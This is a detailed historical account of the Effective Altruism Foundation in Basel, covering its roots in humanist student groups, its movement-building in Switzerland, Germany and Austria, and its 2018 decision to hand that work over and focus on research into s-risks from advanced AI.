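# How the Effective Altruism Foundation built effective altruism in Switzerland, Germany and Austria, and why it stopped

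## What was the Effective Altruism Foundation, and where did it come from?

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a charity in Basel, Switzerland, with a sister association in Germany. Between 2012 and 2018, EAF and its predecessors built the effective altruism movement in Switzerland, Germany and Austria. They supported volunteer-run local groups, held conferences, sent speakers to universities, and produced articles, videos and teaching materials in German. The three countries eventually had more than 30 local groups. At the end of 2018, EAF began to hand this work to other organisations so it could concentrate on research into how advanced artificial intelligence might cause extreme suffering. EAF has been in formal liquidation since December 2024.

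### Effective altruism, suffering and s-risks

Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. They typically ask which use of a resource, such as 1,000 francs or a forty-year career, would help most. Much of the movement's early work therefore went into comparing charities by how much they achieve with the same amount of money.

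Effective altruists disagree about what counts as the most good. EAF was shaped by suffering-focused ethics, a group of moral views that put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness, and it described its projects as "aimed at doing the most good in terms of reducing suffering". Some people with such views give severe pain more weight than an equal amount of pleasure, while others think that only suffering counts. They rarely disagree with other effective altruists about malaria or factory farming, but they often do about the distant future. Many effective altruists care most about humanity's survival because it would allow an enormous number of good lives. People with suffering-focused views ask first how bad the future could become and how to prevent the worst outcomes.

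An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. Researchers at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), EAF's research project, developed the concept to describe a class of dangers from advanced AI. Conflict is a common example. If two very capable AI systems had incompatible goals, one might threaten to create vast suffering to win a concession from the other, and then carry out the threat.

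Until the end of 2017, EAF called its whole movement-building project "outreach", its term for introducing effective altruism to people who did not yet know about it. EAF renamed the project "Community" for 2018 because by then the work also included supporting people who had already joined and deepening their involvement.

### A circle of students and freethinkers

EAF grew out of a group of young people around GBS Switzerland, the Swiss chapter of a German humanist foundation, the Giordano Bruno Stiftung. Several of them were giving talks about effective altruism before they had much of an organisation. Lucius Caviola, who became a psychologist, describes himself as a co-founder and former director of EAF. He lists on his website a 2012 talk at the University of St. Gallen. In it, he told his audience how to do good through their careers, which cognitive biases would get in their way, and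 why helping the world might also help them.

Adriano Mannino studied philosophy and law in Bern and Zurich. According to the Parmenides Foundation's *Adriano Mannino* profile, he co-founded and led three non-profits in human rights, animal rights and AI safety, the same fields the Basel circle went into. His talks included one at the technical university ETH Zurich on how to save 10,000 lives with scientific thinking, and one at the University of Basel on effective altruism for all sentient beings.

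Others ran the student groups. An undated Giordano Bruno Stiftung directory lists a contact for each Swiss university group: Tobias Pulver in Bern, Lukas Gloor in Zurich, Massimo Mannino in St. Gallen and Sara Savona in Basel. All four had GBS Switzerland e-mail addresses. The Basel and Zurich groups were called "frei denken" ("think freely"), in the manner of freethinkers' clubs, while those in Bern and St. Gallen were called THINK, short for The High Impact Network, a chain of effective altruist student groups that began abroad. Gloor went on to work on FRI's research. Jonas Vollmer, another of the founders, was placing EAF's volunteers by 2015 and later became one of its executive directors.

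Holly Morgan, who had helped to start the movement in Oxford, met this circle at a weekend camp in a Swiss ski resort, evidently in 2013. About 30 people came, mostly Swiss, with the rest from Britain, Ireland and Canada. In The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Camp in Switzerland*, she recalled sessions on careers, fundraising, personal identity and the suffering of wild animals, between games, singing and hiking. She particularly remembered a talk on how new ideas spread, whose lesson was that a movement starts to grow more or less by itself only once it has reached roughly a tenth of the people in a social system. Effective altruism was still far below that level, so anyone who accepted this had a reason to do outreach.

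Morgan also noticed that the Swiss cared more about animals than effective altruists in the English-speaking world. She thought their biggest success so far was a brief ban on meat in their university cafeteria, which led to about 150 newspaper articles and a talk show appearance.

It is more likely that the same people ran a humanist chapter and an effective altruism circle side by side, with effective altruism gradually taking over the chapter's programme, than that a humanist association discovered effective altruism and converted. The dates don't fit a conversion very well, since Caviola was giving his talk in 2012 and the German parent foundation took up effective altruism as a joint project only in August 2014. Morgan also counted GBS Switzerland among the organisations that the Swiss effective altruists had themselves set up, along with the student groups, FRI and a Swiss branch of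 Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity.

### What the humanist network supplied

The Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Think Tank for Humanism and Enlightenment* presents the parent foundation as a source of rational, evidence-based alternatives to the traditional religions. In 2014 the foundation campaigned for assisted dying, against public subsidies for church congresses, and for basic rights for great apes. Its supporters already liked arguments from science and were used to hearing that animals have moral claims, so they were a sympathetic first audience for a movement that wanted to include chickens and pigs among those it helped.

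The project appealed to humanist readers on grounds of consistency. Its introduction for them, the Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Effective Altruism*, relied on a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, to whom the Stiftung had given a prize. You pass a pond where a child is drowning. You can wade in safely, but you will ruin a 500-euro suit. Nearly everyone would wade in, judging that a child's life matters more than 500 euros of personal luxury. The introduction argued that it would be contradictory to judge differently when a donation could save a child far away. This argument didn't depend on religious duty, which suited the readers. The introduction then moved from aid charities to animal advocacy and GBS Switzerland's campaign for more vegetarian and vegan meals in public canteens.

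The network also supplied halls, speakers and partners, which helped a young group with a handful of staff fill rooms it could not have filled under its own name. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2014*, its annual report, records about 300 guests at the launch of GBS Switzerland at the University of Zurich on 8 April 2014. The draw was a new book by Michael Schmidt-Salomon, the Stiftung's spokesman. In June the Swiss freethinkers' association and GBS Switzerland held an event in Zurich on development aid "from missionary work to effective altruism". In September GBS Switzerland joined the freethinkers and the Swiss Skeptics to stage the Denkfest, a four-day festival of science and critical thinking at which the biologist Richard Dawkins spoke.

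German donors could also give to the joint project through the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, which passed on €133,056 in 2014 without taking a cut. That was almost a quarter of all the donations the foundation received that year, and about a third of the CHF 483,978 that GBS Switzerland raised for charities working internationally. The two organisations reported that the donations had paid for 13,735 mosquito nets and 99,467 deworming tablets and had spared 626,342 animals from factory farming, though the number of animals must be an estimate. The humanists brought the circle donors and a public more than a budget, because the German money was meant for selected aid projects and can have done little to pay for offices or organisers in Basel.

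Some of the ties lasted. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the German foundation's advisory board. In 2015 he, Mannino, Gloor, David Althaus and others wrote a policy paper on the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence, which EAF published, so AI was on the group's agenda three years before EAF gave up movement-building. Metzinger later joined EAF's academic advisory board, and Althaus became president of the foundation.

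### Talks, camps and blog posts: the work of 2014

The group's activities in 2014 best show how it worked before it had a foundation. The Effective Altruism Foundation counts 20 talks and meetups by the student group in Basel, 11 in Bern and 9 in St. Gallen. The organisers also arranged several talks at other universities, six networking meetups and two three-day camps, published around 70 blog posts, and contributed to the Denkfest.

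These activities supported one another. Public talks drew students who had never heard of effective altruism. Those who liked it could come back for regular meetups, and the organisers followed up one-on-one with people who showed interest. The keenest spent three days together at the camps. The group's first employees came largely from this pool, and most had already volunteered for GBS Switzerland or EAF. The organisers used the blog and a German newsletter to keep in touch with people who lived too far away to attend.

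The method was cheap. Movement-building and general operations together cost CHF 110,894 in 2014, including bookkeeping, fundraising and fitting out an office as well as the talks and camps. It is harder to judge how well the method worked, because forty talks and meetups at three universities is a measure of effort, not of how many people came back, gave money or changed their careers.

### Three legal bodies and several founding years

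GBS Switzerland was a *Verein*, a membership association under Swiss law, with its seat in Basel. It existed before its public launch in Zurich in April 2014, when its German parent called it "newly founded". It had already produced an activity report for 2013, and Morgan had listed it among the circle's creations.

In the summer of 2013 the circle set up another association in Basel, Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH), to connect its various groups and projects. EACH and GBS Switzerland divided their work largely for tax reasons. EACH obtained tax-deductible status a little earlier, so some large early donors gave to EACH, and EACH hired some of the staff. Both associations then paid for the same work, so the accounts of either one show only part of the activity. In 2014, GBS Switzerland put CHF 65,397 into movement-building and operations, and EACH put in CHF 45,497.

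The foundation replaced both GBS Switzerland and EACH in 2015. GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to EAF in November and has been inactive ever since. EACH dissolved on 15 December. According to that year's accounts, EAF received CHF 289,006 from GBS Switzerland and CHF 6,502 from EACH. The German humanists of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung stayed involved in the joint project until the end of 2017, when they handed it over to EAF completely, according to the Stiftung's *Effektiver Altruismus*.

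The change from a Swiss association to a foundation meant there were no longer members who could outvote the board at a general assembly. A foundation's board governs it within the purpose set by its charter, supervised by a public authority. EAF's charter sets the purpose of improving the lives of as many sentient beings as extensively as possible, using scientific methods. The joint project with the German humanists had used almost the same wording in 2014. The charter also lists poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and future technologies, and commits the foundation to promoting effective altruism. This was broad enough to cover both student meetups in Bern and research on AI.

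Sources disagree about when EAF began because they count from different events. EAF dated its community work from 2012. FRI and the first EACH date from 2013, and GBS Switzerland launched publicly in 2014. The legal body that carried the EAF name was founded in 2015.

The national association in Switzerland that uses the abbreviation EACH today is a different body from the association of 2013, although they share a name. It has two full-time organisers and, by Effective Altruism Switzerland's count, around 200 active members.

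### The other projects under the same roof

EAF always did other work besides movement-building. Sentience Politics, launched in 2013, ran ballot initiatives for animals and became independent in 2017. FRI, also launched in 2013, researched s-risks. Raising for Effective Giving, founded in 2014, persuaded professional poker players to donate part of their winnings and has raised more than $14 million for charities. In 2016 EAF launched a ballot initiative to increase the city of Zurich's spending on development aid and make it more effective. In November 2019, 70% of voters accepted a counterproposal that raised the city's aid budget from about $3 million to about $8 million a year.

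## How did EAF recruit people and support local groups?

EAF took over a handful of Swiss student groups from its predecessors in 2015, and by the end of 2017 it was supporting 32 local groups in Switzerland, Germany and Austria. Recruiting was informal at first. *Discussion article for the meetup : Effective Altruism Meetup Switzerland* (2015) invited people to an EACH evening in Basel in March 2015 with no formal programme, only talking, eating and having fun. That October, the first issue of the international EA Newsletter (2015) announced that EAF wanted people to join a new hub in Berlin. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Our plans for 2017*, EAF opened its headquarters there in 2016 and grew from 13 to more than 25 full-time posts.

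Most of these people worked on other projects. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) reports that it and its two predecessors together spent CHF 131,413 on outreach in 2015, or 11.7% of their total spending. For 2018, EAF budgeted CHF 268,571 and three to four full-time staff for this work. That was too few people to run groups in three countries, so volunteers ran them, and EAF tried to save the volunteers time and improve their work.

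### Help for local groups

Local group organisers were often students who had only recently heard of effective altruism. They had to explain it to others, find rooms, advertise events and keep people coming back. EAF wrote a German guide to these tasks and supplied slides, leaflets and flyer templates, so organisers didn't have to translate English material or design their own. It also listed the region's groups and events, and advised organisers individually and through a Facebook group. In 2017 it asked the groups what else they needed and revised its website based on their answers.

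For the winter semester of 2017/18, EAF offered to pay for speakers to give introductory talks to any local group in Germany. According to EAF's *Annual Review 2017*, nearly a dozen groups had accepted before the semester ended. An experienced speaker usually draws a bigger audience than a fellow student and can answer harder questions, which leaves the local organisers free to meet people and collect e-mail addresses. The number of groups that accepted is better evidence of demand than the number of guides and leaflets on offer, because a group had to find a date and an audience before it could use a speaker.

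EAF also held meetings for the organisers, the first in Berlin in October 2016. In 2017 it held a one-day meeting in May with 40 participants and a two-day meeting in October with 25. There were about 30 groups, so several can't have sent anyone in October. At the meetings, organisers heard talks, discussed their groups' goals and strategy in workshops, and got to know one another. EAF concluded from the feedback that the meetings had helped the groups a lot with their plans. It intended to hold two more in 2018, but *Our plans for 2019* reports only one.

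Two other organisations supported groups in the same towns. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), based in Britain, supports the movement worldwide. The Local Effective Altruism Network (LEAN), a project of the charity Rethink Charity, helped people start and run groups in many countries. EAF, CEA and LEAN had an undated joint plan, *Local EA Groups*, which divided up tasks such as sending organisers free books to lend out. The plan also lists ways the effort might fail: mentors could lose interest, the organisations could duplicate one another's work, and founders of new groups could do too little outreach. It names Tobias Pulver, who had been the contact for the Bern student group, as EAF's manager for local groups.

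By the summer of 2017, CEA, LEAN and EAF had a fairly clear division of work. CEA gave groups money and one-to-one mentoring. LEAN looked for people who could start groups in new places, and offered free websites, e-mail addresses and conference calls. EAF did the work that required speaking German or visiting groups nearby. All three shared a newsletter, a Facebook group and an annual survey of groups, and an organiser could ask any of them for help. This arrangement made good use of EAF's position, but it makes EAF's contribution hard to isolate. A group in Cologne or Vienna that existed mainly because of two determined students might also have a CEA grant, a LEAN website and slides from EAF.

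### Conferences in Basel and Berlin

EAF ran three EAGx conferences, in Basel in 2015 and in Berlin in 2016 and 2017. These are regional events that local organisers hold under a shared international brand. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism (*CEA's 2019 Annual Review*), they have more introductory content than EA Global, the movement's main conference series.

The first Berlin conference lasted one day, 8 October 2016. *Effective Altruism Global X Berlin 2016* (2016), the Effective Altruism Foundation's registration page, lists four topics: development aid, animal advocacy, emerging technologies and career choice. Each had an introductory and an advanced talk, so newcomers and experienced members could attend the same event. Tickets cost €50, or €25 for students, which went towards the venue. Three of the six speakers on the page came from EAF or its projects. The others were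 a moral philosopher from Siena, a manager at a charity that uses mass media to improve health, and an economist at the Swiss National Bank who sat on the board of the Bern group.

More than 250 people came. EAF called the day a great success but admitted that it had set aside too few resources for planning. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Effective Altruism Global X Berlin 2017* (2017) forecast about 300 attendees for the 2017 conference, and 350 came to the two-day event at the Technical University. EAF also reported better feedback than the year before. It then considered requiring applications for future conferences, which would have given it more control over who came but turned away some of the curious newcomers an EAGx is partly for.

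EAF planned more conferences than it held. In 2016 it dropped a conference on poverty it had planned with the Geneva group, because it was too close to other events and EAF had too few staff. It planned at least two EAGx conferences for 2017, with Berlin, Zurich and Munich as possible locations, and held one. It expected to hold another in Berlin or Zurich in autumn 2018, but its own list of conferences ends with Berlin 2017. Torges and Vollmer did not explain this in their review of 2018. A shortage of staff time is the most likely explanation, since EAF had already found that a conference took more work than it had expected, and by late 2018 it was preparing to hand its community work to others.

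The Sentience Conference of May 2016 was bigger than that year's EAGx. Sentience Politics, EAF's project for animals, ran it at the Free University in Berlin, according to Animal Ethics, an advocacy group that took part. More than 300 participants and 25 speakers spent two days discussing effective ways to reduce suffering. Speakers included Tobias Leenaert, the founder of a Belgian vegetarian organisation, and Lucius Caviola, then EAF's executive director. The turnout is weak evidence of growth in the German-speaking area, because people came from all over the world.

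### A website, talks and the press

At the end of 2016, people who had heard a talk or read an article about effective altruism could find no German introduction to its basic ideas except on EAF's own website. EAF warned that a new site would be expensive and depend on donations, but launched effektiveraltruismus.de in the summer of 2017. The site had a simple introduction with links to further reading, a guide to choosing an ethical career, information for local groups, and a way to make tax-deductible donations to more than 30 organisations. EAF also used a German newsletter and social media to keep in touch with people who were already interested.

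EAF also looked for large audiences. Jan Dirk Capelle introduced effective altruism at TEDxDresden in October 2016, and Torges gave a TEDx talk in Frankfurt in 2017. Talks like these remain useful afterwards because organisers can send the recordings to people who missed a group's first event.

EAF counts more than 150 media appearances between 2014 and 2019. Those in 2016 included reports in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and on the broadcasters SRF and 3sat. Deutschlandfunk Kultur and Spiegel Online followed in 2017. By then EAF wanted only the best opportunities, especially formats that allowed it to discuss effective altruism in depth. Many organisers had come to distrust short reports because an article might reduce the movement to the advice to take a well-paid job and give the money away, and readers who met that version first could be hard to persuade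 later.

The total of 150 is a poor guide to how well the media work went, because it includes any coverage of effective altruism or EAF, whoever prompted it, and counts a passing mention the same as a long radio conversation. Once EAF started turning down requests, a lower total could even have meant that the policy was working.

### Why scholarship foundations stood in for Oxford

In Britain and the United States, effective altruists can find unusually able and ambitious students at Oxford, Cambridge and the Ivy League universities, which select for them. In Germany, such students are spread much more evenly across universities. Muehlhaeuser argues on the movement's online forum that students differ little from one German city to another, so an average German university has far fewer likely recruits than Oxford. He also thinks that free tuition leads many people to enrol without taking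 their studies very seriously, so fewer would put real time into a group.

Germany does select students nationally through its scholarship foundations, the most prestigious of which is the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes. In 2017 Torges, Vollmer and their colleague Max Daniel gave workshops at its seminar on effective altruism, which Alfredo Parra helped to organise. More than 120 people attended, about a third as many as at EAGxBerlin, and the Studienstiftung had already selected promising students.

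EAF planned more of these weekend seminars for 2018. It thought the scholarship foundations' students were probably the best German equivalent of the talent at elite universities, and it had noticed that many of its most motivated people first discovered effective altruism through the foundations. The second reason is stronger because it rests on experience, although EAF gave no figures. Scholarship holders also know one another, so one enthusiastic person can bring in several more. But the foundations select good students, who are not necessarily willing to change careers to help strangers or animals.

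The idea of reaching out to scholarship holders outlasted EAF's involvement. The Swiss Study Foundation's *Effective altruism an attempt to do good better* (2022) describes a weekend that scholarship holders led themselves, and in 2025 the German national association, EAD, again chose them as a promising audience.

### Pulver's model of a local group

Pulver noticed that organisers had read plenty of theory about building a community but didn't know how to put it into practice. Many agreed, for example, that impact in effective altruism is "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few people achieve far more than everyone else, without knowing what this meant for their own group. In 2018 he wrote a practical model, evidently the guide to running local groups that Torges and Vollmer list among that year's work.

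Pulver thought a group should find very capable people, develop them and help them have more impact. It should not expect to do much direct good itself, because the most valuable work usually needs specialist skills and a professional setting. Volunteers in a university town are better than most at giving interested people time, company and good arguments. He therefore advised organisers to concentrate on their most engaged members and those members' careers instead of constantly recruiting, and to put learning ahead of public events. His model divides the work into three stages.

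**Finding people** was to start a few weeks before lectures began and end with an introductory event early in the semester. Pulver thought personal invitations worked exceptionally well, so he told organisers to write to their friends and ask every member to do the same. He also told them to collect e-mail addresses at the university's fair for new students and to approach groups likely to be sympathetic, such as secular humanists and scholarship holders. The event could be a talk, a workshop or an informal gathering. A talk made most sense for a group with an excellent speaker or few newcomers of its own. The aim was to get people to sign up for a seminar or meet an organiser for coffee. Organisers were to provide snacks so that people would stay longer, and to speak to as many guests as they could.

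**Involving the interested** began with a conversation over coffee, where an organiser could find out what someone already knew and answer their particular doubts, then send them a personal reading list. Pulver thought that if a group did only one thing, it should hold these conversations. Next came a seminar, held either in weekly two-hour sessions over three or four weeks or over one or two days. Participants had to register and answer a few questions, which kept the group small and screened out people with little interest. His sample programme covered core concepts, how to choose between causes, the movement and its organisations, and rational thinking. Pulver told organisers to offer the ideas without selling them, since anyone who needed a hard sell was unlikely to become very involved.

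Pulver expected the earlier work to show results in members' career planning. Members met to write and criticise "A/B/Z" plans, which set out a preferred path, nearby alternatives, and a fallback if everything went wrong. His first measure of success was the number of members whose plan A was a priority career recommended by 80,000 Hours, the movement's career advice charity. The second was the number who received coaching, went to an EA Global conference, or pledged a share of their income to charity. Discussion groups and retreats deepened members' knowledge, and regular social evenings helped latecomers get involved.

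The advice makes sense if a few people account for most of the good a group does. An hour spent on a committed member's career could then be worth more than a lecture to a hundred strangers. But organisers have to guess early who those few are, and someone who is shy, busy or slow to be persuaded may get less attention and drift away. The model also fits a university better than a city. An organiser in Toronto pointed out that people of different ages and professions might not take to a seminar the way students do.

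### Second thoughts about outreach

About a year later, Pulver had become less sure of the first two stages. He explained his doubts to the planners of a national network in a forum comment on Herwix and colleagues' *Announcing plans for a German Effective Altruism Network focused on Community Building* (2019). The comment is by someone at EAF called Tobias, who must be Pulver because he refers to his own guide, its section on outreach and its "EA seminar".

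He no longer stood by several of his outreach recommendations or by the seminar for new members. He now thought that people who suit a group in the long run are often motivated enough to read about the ideas by themselves, so trying to teach them might add little. He said he was not very confident of this and that people who had run such seminars might know better. He had also seen groups enthusiastically adopt websites and contact databases and then neglect them, partly because organisers left without handing things over. He advised starting with basic support and a few important events.

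Alexander Herwix, a doctoral student who helped to run the Cologne group, thought more highly of introductory workshops. One of the group's organisers had run a series of four in Cologne and Stanford, and the participants, about 80 in total, rated them well above an average workshop. Herwix found that beginners particularly wanted training in rational thinking and help with their careers. But he agreed that only a small fraction of those who came became deeply involved, and said he didn't know what to make of that.

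Herwix had evidence that people enjoyed the workshops and wanted more of them, while Pulver doubted that workshops changed who eventually joined. They could both be right if most participants enjoyed the workshops but didn't stay involved, and the few who stayed would have joined anyway through their own reading. Pulver's argument is weaker for activities that first introduced people to effective altruism than for the seminar, because even a determined reader has to hear of effective altruism somewhere. Settling the question would have required comparing similar people who did and didn't get a place on a course, and neither man had such a comparison.

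### Full rooms and lasting members

EAF listed among its mistakes of 2016 that it had too few resources to define goals and check systematically whether it was reaching them. The figures it gave for 2017 were still mostly numbers of participants and of groups using a service. They are good evidence that EAF could attract people to its events, including those that took up a weekend. But one student could have attended both Berlin conferences, an organiser meeting and the scholarship seminar, so adding up the attendances doesn't give the number of people EAF reached. The total of 32 groups also doesn't show how large or active each group was.

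For 2018 EAF chose career coaching sessions as its main measure of conferences and group support, since only someone with a serious interest was likely to want one. Commenting on the plan by Herwix and colleagues, a user called Jonas, almost certainly Vollmer, similarly urged the planners to track the quality of groups and members more than their numbers. He thought career changes were a much better sign of success than donations by students. A CEA employee asked whether Germany had fewer effective altruists per head than Britain or Norway because too few people had heard of the movement or because too few stayed. Answering that would require tracking the people who came to a first event in 2016 to see who was still active two or three years later.

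Some of them stayed. Jasper Götting interned at EAF, went on a speaking tour in 2017, ran the group in Osnabrück and then the one in Hannover, and by 2019 was helping to plan the national network. It is harder to know what he would have done without EAF. CEA and LEAN would still have offered him support, most of the reading was available in English, and by Pulver's later reasoning, someone that committed might well have become involved on his own.

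## Why did EAF give up outreach for research?

EAF gave up movement-building in two steps. In 2017 new management cut the organisation back after a year of very fast growth, and for 2018 it redirected outreach towards people already committed to effective altruism. In late 2018 it decided to hand over this work as well, so its staff could focus on research into s-risks, the risks of astronomical suffering from advanced AI.

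### A year of hurried growth

EAF doubled its staff in 2016, from about 12.5 full-time equivalents to 25, and began to expand Sentience Politics, its project for animals, abroad. By the end of the year it was struggling to keep up. EAF listed spreading its resources over too many projects as one of its mistakes. A policy paper on reducing poverty was late, and people who asked for advice on donations waited a long time for an answer. A petition in Berlin started several months late because it was unclear who at Sentience Politics had the authority to make decisions.

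Adriano Mannino, one of the founders, resigned as president and left the board at around the same time. EAF's announcement cited strategic differences between Mannino and the management, his plans to concentrate on research and writing, and possible conflicts of interest with new projects he wanted to co-found. He most likely resigned at the end of 2016, when EAF said its executive management changed. The announcement is undated, but in it EAF looked back on four years of his work, and its community work began in 2012. EAF did not explain the strategic differences. Attributing them to AI would be a guess, since Mannino had co-written EAF's 2015 policy paper on the subject.

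The new management reviewed the whole organisation and concluded that parts of it had grown too fast without enough long-term planning. According to EAF, staff fell to 18.5 full-time equivalents by the end of 2017, and half of the reduction came from making Sentience Politics independent. EAF thought the smaller team achieved about as much as the larger one had, because its members could coordinate more easily.

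EAF tried to write a comprehensive strategy in early 2017, but the attempt largely failed because it was too rigid and the staff held too few meetings about the main questions. EAF started again late in the year with smaller goals and more discussion. By then it was calling itself a "project incubator" instead of a think tank and had added s-risks to its vision statement. It wanted to do fewer things and had named the distant future as a special concern, but it had not yet decided against outreach.

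### From "Outreach" to "Community"

When Outreach became "Community" for 2018, EAF stopped treating growth as a main aim. It reasoned that newcomers could now find good introductions to effective altruism, including some in German, so its staff could do more by helping interested people get further. It planned to seek personal contact with the most committed people, hold one or two multi-day workshops, and perhaps pay a few local organisers to try new activities. The plan matched Pulver's advice that groups concentrate on their most engaged members.

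The project now had two goals. The first was to strengthen the effective altruism movement in general, which EAF measured by the number of career coaching sessions people took up with 80,000 Hours or EAF. The second was to reduce s-risks directly, which EAF measured by changes in people's career plans, such as taking a well-paid job to fund work on s-risks. A student who decided after coaching to work on malaria would add to the first measure but not the second.

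Counting coaching sessions was a flawed measure because EAF provided some of them itself and could raise the total by offering more. It therefore planned to have outsiders judge how many of its own sessions had been valuable.

EAF had given informal career advice before, mainly to people who wanted a suffering-focused view of their choices. For 2018 it planned to advertise this advice more openly and coordinate it with 80,000 Hours. It also said that any new projects would probably take money from Community and fundraising, and did not mention FRI, its research group. Management already wanted to protect research more than any other part of EAF.

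### The decision of late 2018

A year later, Torges and Vollmer announced that EAF would transfer most of its community-building to CEA, LEAN and the local groups. Their only stated reason was that EAF wanted to "focus more on our core priorities". In 2019, a reader of the plans for the German Effective Altruism Network asked why EAF had withdrawn. EAF replied that its core priority was research on preventing s-risks from AI, and that 2018 had seemed a good time for a handover because CEA had just added staff and begun giving grants for community-building.

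Neither explanation includes a claim that movement-building had failed. Doubts about it appeared later, when Pulver questioned some of his own outreach advice in 2019 and, according to EA Germany, today's national association, Vollmer called national groups "a solution in search of a problem" in an unpublished 2022 paper. It would be wrong to assume that EAF had these doubts in 2018, when it still counted its guide for local groups and its retreat for organisers among the year's work.

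EAF wasn't short of money. It had reserves of $1.4 million, enough for 18 months, and told donors who were undecided between causes that they had good reason to give elsewhere that year. But a very small number of donors supplied 80% of its funding. EAF also stopped letting donors earmark gifts for particular projects, except perhaps large ones, so supporters who cared mainly about local groups could no longer easily fund EAF's work with those groups.

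Community-building was one of several activities that EAF cut back. It planned to keep raising several million dollars a year for other charities without trying to expand this work, and to finish its ballot initiative in Zurich without starting another. EAF intended to put the money and staff time it saved into its own research, workshops for researchers, and grants to people working on related questions elsewhere.

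### Advice from other longtermists

EAF gave more background at the end of 2019. Longtermists, the effective altruists who give great weight to the distant future, mostly worked on preventing human extinction and had little contact with the smaller group working on s-risks, although both groups worried about AI. EAF thought this was one reason its research got less attention than it could have. It had spent several years asking other longtermists for criticism, and in response it decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research. It also said it considered the research more pressing anyway.

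This helps explain why EAF wanted to become a research organisation, but less so why it stopped supporting local groups, because sending a speaker to an introductory evening in Hannover is very different from arguing publicly that suffering matters most.

The rapprochement led to two sets of communication guidelines in 2019. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) addressed people who wanted to reduce suffering in the distant future, and argued that following the guidelines would greatly help people with other values. It discouraged writers from promoting the view that the future will probably contain more bad than good, and encouraged anyone who discussed such views to include some of the best arguments against them. Beckstead's *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* in turn asked other longtermists to pay more attention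 to the concerns of people with suffering-focused views.

Critics thought the exchange was one-sided. One reader objected on the movement's forum that suffering-focused writers had to weaken the case for their own values, while the others only had to mention dangers they already had reason to care about. Vollmer replied that writers were meant to do much the same thing under both documents: present their own views honestly, and acknowledge moral uncertainty and the arguments that mattered to others. He thought balanced arguments would also persuade more people in effective altruism, and said most of the people EAF had consulted approved.

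Simon Knutsson (2019), a philosopher who had worked at FRI, was troubled by the money involved. Beckstead worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, and was one of two people who investigated its July 2019 grant of $1 million to EAF. Knutsson gathered from an EAF manager that EAF might not have received the grant without its guidelines, and he asked whether part of the purpose was to silence pessimistic views. Neither organisation answered his questions about this. He stressed that he was not accusing anyone at EAF of malice. Neither the grant nor the guidelines can have directly caused EAF's withdrawal from outreach, because EAF had announced it months before.

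### Research overtakes outreach in the accounts

EAF's accounts show that research had begun to grow relative to outreach long before 2018. The comparison is clearest without the grants that EAF and its predecessors passed on to other charities, which made up more than 60% of spending in the early years. In 2014, GBS Switzerland and EACH spent CHF 795,369, including CHF 494,935 in grants. Of the remaining CHF 300,434, they spent CHF 110,894, or 37%, on movement-building and operations. In 2015, spending without grants was CHF 391,271, of which CHF 131,413, or 34%, went to outreach.

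The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) reports that its board allocated CHF 877,918 in unrestricted donations for 2016, including CHF 279,592 to outreach and CHF 438,622 to FRI. EAF's provisional budget for 2018 was CHF 953,679.

| Year | Basis of the percentages | Outreach or Community | Research or FRI |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2014 | Spending without grants | 37% | 10% |
| 2015 | Spending without grants | 34% | 18% |
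| 2016 | Division of unrestricted donations | 32% | 50% |
| 2018 | Provisional budget | 28% | 33% |

The categories changed from year to year, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The 2014 figure for outreach includes general operations. By 2018, EAF had moved its service for tax-deductible donations from Community to fundraising. The 2018 total also includes a project on wild-animal suffering that had its own donors; without it, Community's share would be 33% and FRI's 39%. Much of the apparent decline in outreach's share may therefore come from changes in how EAF categorized its spending. In francs, the 2018 budget for Community was about twice what EAF and its predecessors had spent on outreach in 2015.

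The rise of research is much clearer. The board gave FRI half of the money it was free to allocate in 2016, two years before EAF announced that it would hand over community-building. Donors who chose a project themselves that year gave almost equally to Outreach (CHF 50,672) and FRI (CHF 52,394). The board considered donors' wishes when it divided the rest, but it also relied on its own judgement of which projects were most effective and could use more money.

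### How strong was the argument?

EAF did not set out its case step by step, but its published reasons come down to three premises:

1. Work on s-risks matters more than general movement-building, and very few people do it.
2. EAF's staff didn't have enough time to do both well.
3. Other organisations could take over movement-building.

How much s-risks matter depends partly on ethics. EAF recommended itself most strongly to donors who held suffering-focused views and wanted to improve the long-term future. It thought other donors might also support the work, either because s-risks received so little attention or because those donors were unusually pessimistic about the future. EAF was right that s-risks were neglected. When a reader asked how its research differed from that of other organisations, EAF pointed to its philosophical focus, which in practice meant studying conflict involving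 AI systems. Few other researchers had made that their main subject.

There was much less evidence that a small team could do anything about the problem. EAF's researchers had published in academic journals, and two of their entries were runners-up for a prize in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One entry proposed giving an AI system a "surrogate goal", an extra, harmless goal that anyone who wanted to threaten the system would target instead of something that really mattered. The Global Priorities Institute in Oxford had also cited several of EAF's publications in its research agenda. This suggested that other researchers took the work seriously, but it didn't show how much the work reduced any risk. EAF was giving up an established activity for one whose value it could estimate only very roughly. Readers had complained that the research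 was often too long and broad. EAF counted its failure to publish a research agenda of its own among its mistakes of 2018, and it later admitted that it was still substantially uncertain about its strategic goals at the end of that year.

**The shortage of staff time** was real. Community work was due to occupy three to four of the 11 to 16 full-time equivalents in EAF's main projects in 2018, so handing it over could free about a quarter of that time. Staff who advised student groups couldn't necessarily do research in decision theory, but EAF also needed people to organise research workshops, advise researchers and make grants, which was closer to what its community staff already did. EAF later found that it had underestimated how much the change would alter everyone's daily work.

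EAF was probably shorter of managers' attention than of money, which makes this the best-supported of the three premises. With 18 months of reserves, it could presumably have hired someone else to look after the groups, but that person would have needed supervision and administrative support. EAF had taken on more interns than it could supervise in 2017, and in 2018 it was too slow to relieve its overworked operations staff.

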